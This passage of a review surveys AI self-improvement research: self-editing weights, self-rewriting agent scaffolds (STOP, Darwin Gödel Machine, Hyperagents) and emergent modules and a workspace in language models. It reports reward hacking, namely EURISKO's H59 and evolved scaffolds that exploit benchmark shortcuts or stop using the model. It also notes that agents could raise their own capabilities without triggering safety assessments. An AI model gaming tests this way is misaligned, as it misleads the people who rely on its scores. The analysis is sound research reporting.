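| Self-referential weight matrix | The network's own output | The formula that applies each change, and the outer training that sets the starting weights | None for a single change; outer training favours starting weights that lead to low error |
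| Learned optimisers that train one another | Small networks that read the slopes | The practice tasks and the selection rule | How well the networks they train perform |
| SelfWrite | A program written by the model | The tools, the limits on each edit, and the grading | A higher score on 500 hidden maths problems |

SelfWrite starts with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. In each generation, the model answers 500 new maths problems four times each. It can then read its own reasoning and compare its activations, the numbers that its units produce, on problems it solved and problems it failed. In each of eight separate sessions, the model writes one program that produces one edit to its weights. An edit may change each table of weights by at most 10% of its overall size. The system tests every edit on the hidden problems and permanently adds the one that improves results the most,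 if any does. The edited model then writes the next set of programs.

Zhang and Li's instructions to the model suggested a typical edit. It finds the direction, d, in which a layer's average activations on failed problems differ from those on solved ones, and weakens the layer's output in that direction:

new W = W − α d dᵀ W

Here W is a table of weights, d has length 1, and α is the fraction to remove. For example, if a layer's output is (3, 4), d points along the first axis, and α is 0.5, the output becomes (1.5, 4). The model chose where to edit and how strongly, but people came up with the idea for this edit.

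The hidden problems are a better safeguard than EURISKO had. The model can't read them or alter the grading, so an edit can't raise its own score as EURISKO's H59 did. Zhang and Li adopted this test because repeated self-training can drift. However, later sessions receive the scores of earlier edits and the numbers of the problems those edits fixed or broke.

Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 percentage points, and the fifth gained nothing. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the system kept the best of eight edits based on their scores on the same 500 problems. If the scores of eight useless edits varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would still appear to gain about 0.7 points on average.

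A set of 500 problems that played no part in the selection avoids this bias. Accuracy on these problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, or 11 more problems. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for either gain, and they didn't compare the model's edits with random edits of the same size. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's understanding of its own weights and how much came from trying 40 small changes and keeping the best.

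Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model remains an effective editor, but their experiment doesn't show that it became a better one. The gains didn't grow over time, and later generations could also study the programs written by earlier ones. Zhang and Li didn't run Han and colleagues' test, which could settle this by having the original and fourth-generation models write edits for the same copy of the network, with the same record of past attempts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* found a similar gap in robotics research, where none of the studies it reviewed had isolated a gain due to recursion.

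## What do language-model agents gain by rewriting their own code?

SelfWrite had a language model write programs that edited its own weights, but most research on self-modifying agents leaves the weights frozen and lets the model rewrite its scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold revives the idea behind EURISKO. EURISKO had almost no understanding of the changes it made to its rules, whereas a language model has trained on a lot of code and can often write an edit that works. Scaffold edits are also easy to test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that digital systems can try many edits in parallel with few resources, and can often restore an earlier version if one fails.

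### From STOP to the Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), from 2023, was an early system of this kind. Its main part is an improver, a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, then prompts a language model for a better version. STOP then gives the improver its own code to work on (Xie, *Dalek*, 2026). Suppose the first improver requests one new version of a program and returns it. It might rewrite itself to request five versions, run them all and return the one with the highest score. The rewritten improver would work on its own code in the next round. An improver has no task of its own, so it has to be scored on how much it improves other programs.

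With GPT-4, average performance rose from round to round, but with weaker models it fell. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites a similar result, in which a strong model that designed its own improvement process beat fixed procedures, but a medium-strength model did worse than the fixed procedures. Both results fit Yudkowsky's view that a system needs considerable intelligence before it can usefully improve itself.

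A single line of rewrites can get stuck, because the change that raises the score now may leave no good next step. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests, therefore keeps an archive of agents. It begins with one coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A fixed routine examines the parent's code and test results and writes an instruction about what to improve.
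3. The parent follows the instruction and produces a modified copy of itself.
4. The copy attempts a set of coding tasks and, if successful, joins the archive.

The system favours parents that score well and have few working children. In a simplified version of this rule, an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 30% and has five children gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 20% and has no children gets 0.20, so the system is four times as likely to pick it. The second agent scores lower, but the system hasn't yet explored what it could lead to.

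Modifying a scaffold is a coding task, so an agent that improves on the coding benchmark will probably also get better at modifying itself. This wouldn't hold in other fields. An agent that learned to write better poems, for example, wouldn't necessarily edit its own code any better. The designers also wrote the routine in step 2 specifically for coding, and the system can't change it.

### Putting the improver in the same program

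In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced that fixed routine with one that the system can edit. A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as grading an answer, and the meta agent modifies the program. In Han and colleagues' terms, the task agent is the learner and the meta agent is the improver. A parent can change both parts when it produces a modified copy.

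The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls a frozen language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent is the same model with tools for running commands and editing files. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

| System | What it can edit | How it picks what to modify | Acceptance test | What stays fixed |
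|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | It modifies the current improver | A score from running the code | The weights and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent | From an archive, favouring high scores and few children | A coding benchmark | The weights, the routine that writes instructions, the choice of parents and the tests |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The same way | A benchmark for each subject | The weights, the choice of parents and the tests |

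The test in Hyperagents is less strict than in most of the systems described so far. A new agent first attempts a few tasks, and if it does badly, it gets zero for the rest, which saves computation. But evaluated agents join the archive even with low scores, which only make them less likely to become parents. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change how parents were chosen or how agents were tested, partly for safety and partly to isolate the effect of editing the meta agent.

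### Results in coding, paper review and robotics

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark, 80 rounds of modification raised Hyperagents' full score from 0.084 to 0.267. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score had risen from 0.142 to 0.307. Hyperagents therefore did about as well without a routine designed for coding, but its editable improver brought no clear advantage in coding, the one subject where the older system already worked.

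Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other subjects at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that tells a training algorithm how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. These are the median scores on separate test tasks:

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
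|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each subject | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting program scored zero in paper review because it didn't put the model's reply into the required format, so even correct judgments got no credit. One agent's saved notes list its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers separately, and the figures imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers it saw. If the test papers were similar, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5, and the final score of 0.710 would be about 0.2 better than guessing.

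The robotics result is better evidence of a general skill, because the final test differed from the practice task. Agents wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, but in the test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Jumping is the best way to do this, but training can easily settle on standing tall. Hyperagents almost always produced agents whose rewards led to jumping, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced agents whose rewards led only to standing. Even so, the two systems' scores did not differ statistically significantly in either robotics or paper review.

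The two reduced versions of Hyperagents test which parts of the design matter. In one, the initial meta agent made all the modifications. This reproduces ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), an earlier method in which a fixed meta agent programs new task agents. This version did significantly worse than the full system in both subjects, which suggests that improving the meta agent helped.

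The version without an archive also did significantly worse, but it's harder to say why because this version had no acceptance test either. Each new agent replaced its parent, even if it was worse. The result shows that some kind of selection is necessary, but not that an archive is better than keeping the best agent so far.

Five runs is a small sample. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win all five paired comparisons about 3% of the time, so even five wins out of five would only just pass the usual 5% threshold for significance.

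### Taking the improver to a new subject

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs and applied them to grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which those agents had never seen. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not change itself during those rounds. The starting graders all had a median score of zero.

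| Task agent | Meta agent | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 |
| Transferred | Initial | 0.100 |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

The comparison between the first and third rows is very close to the test Han and colleagues proposed. Only the meta agent differed, so the comparison gives clearer evidence than SEAL did that the improver got better. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such benefit when Zhang and colleagues transferred them in the same way.

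But the initial score of zero was again due to a formatting failure. The transferred meta agents came from runs that had already overcome this problem in paper review, so part of their advantage may have been knowing how to fix it. The experiment doesn't show whether they were also better at improving a grader that already worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried one working grader, ProofAutoGrader, which people had designed for this benchmark. Starting with that grader and a transferred meta agent, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601 in 200 rounds. So the system can improve a good existing solution, but they didn't report how much the initial meta agent would have improved the same grader.

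The transferred agents had acquired some useful research methods. One had written code that logged every score and compared the average of the last five results with that of the previous five. Another kept notes on its experiments. These record that generation 55 was 63% accurate at paper review but accepted too few papers, and that generation 66 overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers and scoring 52% accuracy. The agent then wrote stricter criteria for the next version. People already use such methods, but here the system added them to its own process and later versions used them.

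The head start mattered less over time. When Zhang and colleagues let the agents keep modifying their meta agents for 200 rounds, those that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. An agent that started from scratch could apparently develop a good enough improver on its own. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". To show acceleration, they would need to find that each revised improver produces the next one faster or improves it by a growing amount.

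### Learning more from each failure

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies an agent after examining one failed attempt. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) that this wastes information, because other attempts in the archive could help explain the failure. Their system can still make an edit based on one failure, but it can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps to distinguish a weakness in the scaffold from a peculiarity of one task. It can also compare two agents' attempts at the same task. If one agent succeeded because it ran the tests before submitting its code, the other can adopt that step.

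Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of a scaffold and one of them is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the same fault caused a failure on another task, and the two tasks have only three parts in common, an editor that compares the failures can pick from those three, and its chance rises to a third. The proof and simulations both assume that comparing failures narrows the search in this way, so they show how much it would help but not how often real failures share a cause.

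The system chooses parents by a method from HGM, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It pools the results of each agent and all its descendants, then draws a random number for each agent from this distribution:

Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

Here s is the number of successes, f is the number of failures, and κ controls how much the draws vary. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. With κ set to 1, a family with eight successes and two failures has an average draw of 0.75. A family with one success and no failures averages 0.67, but its draws vary more, so it still has a good chance of getting the highest draw.

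On Polyglot, Liu and colleagues' system raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. They then used the same scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reached 96.9%. This suggests that the scaffold's methods are generally useful and don't just correct one model's weaknesses. These scores aren't comparable with the much lower ones for Hyperagents, which used different models.

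In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a smaller part of the scaffold editable. Their system, Recuris, changes only the memory layer, whose four components store skills, track unfinished goals, decide when to retrieve a skill and check whether a goal is complete. A fixed meta agent traces each failure to one of these components and proposes a correction. Recuris keeps the correction only if it fixes the failed tasks without lowering results on a separate set.

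On a customer-service benchmark, revising the scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%, so even leading models can gain from a better scaffold. Yu and colleagues call the process recursive because the revised memory affects what evidence later revisions can use. However, the process doesn't meet Yampolskiy's stricter definition because the meta agent never changes.

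### Rewriting the scaffold or trying again

An evolved scaffold can look better than it is if producing it took many more attempts than the original scaffold received. Xie, reviewing this research, cites a study that controlled for the difference. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold changes with simpler uses of the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and allowed five attempts at each task. The figures are average percentages for three models:

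| Method | Solved without access to tests | Solved at least once in five attempts, with access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2 | Not applicable |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A scaffold adapted separately to each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

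In the first column, the model had to choose or revise its answers without knowing which were right. Evolving one scaffold for all tasks scored slightly lower than making one attempt with the original scaffold. In the second column, tests identified the correct answers, and revising earlier attempts solved the most tasks. Five independent attempts solved more tasks than one scaffold evolved for all tasks, but fewer than a scaffold adapted to each task.

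An evolved scaffold can be useful on later tasks, while repeated attempts must be run in full for each new task, so this comparison may seem unfair to scaffold evolution. To check for such a benefit, Wang and colleagues evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

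The study doesn't refute the results of Hyperagents or the Mendel Gödel Machine. Wang and colleagues tested a different method, AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), for up to five rounds, while Hyperagents ran for at least 80. They also suggest that a better scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a model with a command line and a basic prompt can already solve most of the tasks within its ability.

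The gains were much larger on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the agent must work out unfamiliar rules. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. When they could rewrite only their memory, the two models scored 59.3 and 25.9, so changes to skills and tools accounted for much of the benefit. For example, the agents wrote a tool that compared successive images of a game to find what an action had changed.

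The games gave detailed feedback, and a tool written early could help for the rest of the game. These results show that rewriting code can help an agent learn a difficult task, but because each scaffold adapted to one game, they don't show that the new code would help with other tasks. Repeated attempts seem to be a good use of computation when the model already has a fair chance of success, while new tools seem more useful when a long task repeatedly requires the same ability that the model lacks.

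### Separating better scaffolds from shortcuts

Extra computation isn't the only thing that can inflate a score. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain from a new scaffold into three parts:

total gain = shortcuts + extra computation + remainder

Suppose the original scaffold scores 50 and the evolved one scores 80, but the evolved one calls the model five times as often. If the original scores 56 when given as many calls as the evolved one, extra computation explains 6 points. An analysis agent then looks in the evolved scaffold for code, such as memorised answers, that exploits peculiarities of the benchmark, and disables it under human review. If the evolved scaffold now scores 64, shortcuts explain 16 points. A generally better scaffold explains at most the remaining 8 points, because the analysis may have missed some shortcuts.

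Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method, and found significant gains in 21. On average, they attributed 54% of the gain to shortcuts and 14% to extra computation. Some agents have passed a test without doing what it was meant to measure, much as H59, a rule in EURISKO, got a high Worth score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

The clearest case was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the scaffold for a very small Qwen model until the scaffold succeeded on every task in the search set. By then it had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 and no longer called the Qwen model, so its success did not reflect any improvement in that model. It relied on fixed rules and a list of where objects were likely to be.

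Separate test tasks don't always reveal such shortcuts. LiveMath, a multiple-choice maths benchmark, often includes the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option was right every time it appeared in the tasks used for the search. All three evolution methods found this pattern, which also held in the test set. One evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 test questions with this option, but only 22 of the other 71.

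Genuine gains were more likely on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. For some models, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra computation behind the improvement. But in two of these cases, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks.

Hyperagents is better protected against benchmark shortcuts than most of these systems, because its robotics test used a new task and its meta agents also worked in a new subject. Its published comparisons do less to rule out the effect of extra computation. They test the evolved agents against other evolution methods and human designs, but not against the initial agent with a corrected output format and several attempts per task. That comparison would show how much of the gain in paper review came from a better reviewing method.

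### Do frozen weights set a ceiling?

If the model never changes, improvements to its scaffold might eventually run out. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues start from a simple piece of arithmetic. Let V₀ be the initial quality of a system's work, B the highest quality it can reach, and η₁, η₂ and so on the gains from successive rounds. Then:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If quality starts at 0.4 and can't exceed a limit B of 0.7, future gains can total at most 0.3, so they must shrink towards zero. More rounds bring the system closer to B but don't raise it. The important question is therefore whether a new scaffold can raise B while the weights stay the same.

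Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think an agent can do more by rewriting its scaffold, the code around the model, but only up to a point. They give the example of an agent that writes a script for testing one part of a program in isolation and keeps it for later rounds, so that it can check changes it couldn't check before. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the hands do more but don't make them more skilful. On this view, each scaffold has its own limit, and the model's weights set a higher limit that no scaffold can exceed.

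They state this final limit as an assumption, without proof. The weights most directly limit the code that the model can write, and that code may do things the model can't do itself, as a calculator program does when it multiplies long numbers. The ceiling could therefore be far above the model's unaided performance.

Xie makes a related distinction between what a system can compute and what it keeps. If a model could have written a tool from the start, installing it doesn't extend what the system could compute in principle, but later versions inherit the tool and can build on it. This matters a great deal when time is limited, because an agent that must reinvent a tool for every task may never reach the difficult part.

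Using more agents doesn't necessarily raise the limit either. A system that runs several agents and picks the best answer can do no better than the best answer any of them can reach. A majority vote could beat the best single agent only if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents built on two Claude models, and most of the agents failed on the same 23 of 55 software tasks.

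In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over three rounds of revision. A fixed limit would produce this decline, but the gains would probably have shrunk without one, because the agents stopped working on a task once they had solved it, so the remaining tasks were harder and fewer could still improve. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed also tended to fall as a session went on, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, which suggests that people also make large changes first and small corrections later.

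To find the cause, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that keeps one model fixed and gives it progressively better scaffolds. The simplest would provide no tools, the next would let the model run tests, another would also let it search for code, and the last would let it write tools and keep them. The model would attempt the same tasks many times with each scaffold. If it solved tasks with better scaffolds that it never solved with simpler ones, the result would show that scaffold changes can extend what a frozen model can do.

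The ARC-AGI-3 results from Wang and colleagues are the closest available substitute. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 when it could write its own tools, with the same weights and action budget. This supports the claim that a new scaffold can greatly extend what a frozen model achieves within a given budget. It can't show where the final limit lies, or that the model would never have succeeded with the old scaffold, since Wang and colleagues didn't give it hundreds of attempts.

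According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the safety policies of leading AI companies mostly call for new assessments after changes to training, such as the end of a training run. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between assessments could become much more capable without triggering one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend that auditors also track whether an agent is adding to its own tools, because its abilities can change even when its weights don't.

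## Do learned systems form modules, and do designed modules still help?

A scaffold has separate parts, such as a memory or a set of tools, that a person or a model can replace one at a time. Designers usually don't build such parts into the network inside it, but training may produce some. If it does, a system can have the specialised parts that Yudkowsky thought a mind needs, even though programmers didn't build them. Self-improvement also depends on whether anyone can change those parts separately.

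### How to measure a module

A part of a network can be specialised, removable or reusable, and it may have one of these properties without the others.

One sign of specialisation is a group of units that connect mostly to each other. To look for such groups, researchers treat the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as lines of different strengths. An algorithm then divides the units into groups so that as little connection strength as possible runs between them. A common measure of the result is the normalised cut:

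normalised cut = sum over all groups of (strength leaving the group ÷ total strength attached to the group)

Suppose an algorithm finds two groups of units. Each group's connections have a total strength of 100, of which 10 is shared with the other group. The normalised cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the units were connected at random, about half the strength would run between the groups, and the cut would be about 1. A low cut shows that the groups are separate, but not that each does a recognisable job.

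Researchers test whether a module can be removed separately by using ablation, which means disabling some units and recording which abilities fail. If arithmetic fails and grammar still works, then of the two, only arithmetic depends on those units.

Researchers test for reuse by checking whether two tasks depend on the same part of a network. For example, a network that adds two pairs of numbers could use the same weights for both sums or learn separate weights for each.

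Early results were mixed. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks typically divide into groups of neurons more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber found that common networks failed to reuse their parts, so specialisation seemed to come more easily than reuse.

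### Specialised neurons in language models

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity during well-formed sentences with activity during lists of non-words (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025). AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison on language models. They found units that respond selectively to language and showed that language tasks depend on them, but their search for reasoning units had mixed results. There is also some evidence that models reuse units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that a model doesn't learn a separate mechanism for each kind of grammatical agreement.

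Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They evaluated six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

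For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × slope

The slope measures how much the model's preference for the right answer depends on the neuron. A neuron with activations of 0.9 and 0.4 and a slope of 2 scores 1. A neuron whose activation stays the same scores 0, however active it is.

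Han, Andreas and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks using only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

The scores only estimate a neuron's importance, so the researchers also ran ablations. They took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the altered problem, and measured accuracy on the other tasks:

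| Source of the disabled neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language comes closest to a removable module. A model without its language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept its ability to reason, whereas removing its physical-reasoning neurons instead led it to wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences. The evidence for social reasoning is less clear, because removing its neurons did little damage even to social reasoning itself. Either other neurons can do much of the social reasoning, or the top 0.1% of neurons leaves out many that matter for it.

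Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might explain the overlap. Han, Andreas and colleagues checked this by testing GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions come with the ability to reason, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

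Specialisation saves energy in a brain, because fewer neurons have to be active at once. Training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, so saving energy can't be why it specialises. Han, Andreas and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to keep track of a suspect's motives and a bullet's path at the same time. Separate neurons would also let it learn more physics without disturbing what it knows about people. They did not test this explanation.

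These results support Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence involves specialised parts, but they weaken the case for building those parts by hand. They also fall short of what a seed AI would need. Most of the important neurons differ between two tasks even within the same domain, and different domains share the same layers. Ablation shows where damage affects arithmetic, but not how to replace the damaged part with a better arithmetic module.

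### A shared workspace that nobody programmed

Specialised parts need a way to exchange results. Soar's rules do this through one working memory, and OpenCog's algorithms through the Atomspace. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which describes a similar arrangement in the brain. In this theory, specialised processors work mostly on their own, but some information enters a shared workspace that all of them can use, and a person is conscious of the information in that workspace.

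Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for an equivalent in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

At each layer, a transformer holds a long list of numbers for each word in the text, and later layers read and add to it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the patterns in these numbers that correspond to words the model could say if the occasion arose. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary. Leaving out a normalising step, the calculation is:

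word scores = W J h

Here h is the list of numbers at some layer. J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. W is the table the model normally uses to turn the final layer's numbers into word scores. Gurnee and colleagues computed J by averaging over 1,000 texts. In one text, a pattern for "spider" might mainly make the model more likely to say "eight". Averaging over many texts should remove most such effects and leave the general tendency to say "spider".

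The space of these patterns is called the J-space. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

This small part has a large effect on reasoning. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

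To test whether the patterns worked only because any representation of a spider would, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the hidden steps without the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space.

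Different tasks can use the same pattern. Swapping the "France" pattern for the "China" pattern changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test that included months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may do some arithmetic elsewhere, or it may represent numbers in a way that the J-lens misses.

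The model can also do many things without the J-space. When it read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it misidentify the language and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space patterns across many layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected the model's ability to classify sentiment or extract answers from a text.

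In the middle layers, the network's feed-forward weights also amplify these patterns about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, pass them on with especially little distortion.

### How far the likeness goes

Soar's working memory is a separate store with a known format, while the J-space consists of patterns in the same units that carry everything else, so deleting a block of the network wouldn't remove it. The J-space behaves like a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Researchers don't yet know what causes information to enter it.

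The J-space also has a limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were detectable at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Many more were detectable when the words came from one category, apparently because the model represented the category as a whole. After the model had read eight animal names, reading a single colour replaced most of the animals in the J-space with colours.

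Anthropic published outside researchers' responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, consider the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a version of the theory whose mechanism they can test. They find it most interesting that the workspace emerged through training. But they point out that the brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each word it produces. The model can partly make up for this by reading back the words it has written.

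Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations have a privileged role but aren't convinced that they form a single workspace. The J-lens selects patterns by their effect on later output, so it would tend to find influential ones even if each affected the output through a different mechanism. The attention heads that carry J-space patterns are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but the measurements are averages, and each head might carry only a fraction of the J-space.

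They also note that the theory requires specialised modules for the workspace to connect. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of "clearly encapsulated modules that serve specific functions". Han, Andreas and colleagues found neurons that might be part of such modules, but they studied different models and did not look for a workspace. An experiment could combine the two methods by disabling the physical-reasoning neurons and checking whether physical conclusions disappear from the J-space.

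Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, which makes them less likely to be specific to Claude. Nanda thinks the evidence for a kind of working memory is overwhelming, but that the J-lens only approximates it. He has no strong view on the comparison with the brain.

### Imposing modules on a network

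If modules are useful, designers might do better to build them in and let training determine what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial data produced by known rules, so they knew which examples followed the same rule. They compared ordinary networks with modular ones. Some of the modular networks were given the correct module for each example, and others had to learn which to use. Modules helped when the correct assignment was given, but networks that had to learn it did much worse than those that were given it. They might overuse a few modules, for example, or split one rule among several.

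This distinguishes how useful modules are from how hard it is to learn to use them. LeCun's proposal would avoid some of that difficulty by fixing each module's function in advance, if he has chosen the right functions.

Many large models now use a looser modular design called mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each word to a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". If a layer has 64 equal experts and uses two per word, it does about 3% of the computation needed to run them all. Developers adopted the design mainly for this saving. An expert need not specialise in a subject that a person would recognise, because training optimises the router for good predictions rather than a tidy division of labour.

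Developers can encourage networks to divide more clearly into modules. According to Han, Andreas and colleagues, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) gave experts specialities like those of brain networks, which preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* describes training methods that made simple networks divide more cleanly with little loss of accuracy. Neither result shows that the modules made a network more capable. Easier interpretation could still help with self-improvement, because a system has to find a fault before it can repair it.

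### Modules around the network

Designers can also put modules outside the network, in the scaffold. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language agents in terms borrowed from architectures like Soar. Its framework, CoALA, gives an agent a working memory for the current task and three long-term memories: episodic memory for past events, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for how to act. Procedural memory includes both the model's weights and the agent's code. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

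A coding assistant fixing a bug might retrieve a note about a similar bug from episodic memory and the project's rules from semantic memory. It might then consider two repairs, choose one, run the tests and store the result. If it also rewrites its own code for running tests, it changes its procedural memory, which Sumers and colleagues considered riskier than adding to episodic or semantic memory.

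CoALA is a way of describing agents, so it can't show which modules are worth having. A direct test would remove one module at a time from the same agent and repeat the experiment with stronger models. The results closest to such a test suggest that modules help most when they supply something the model can't produce internally.

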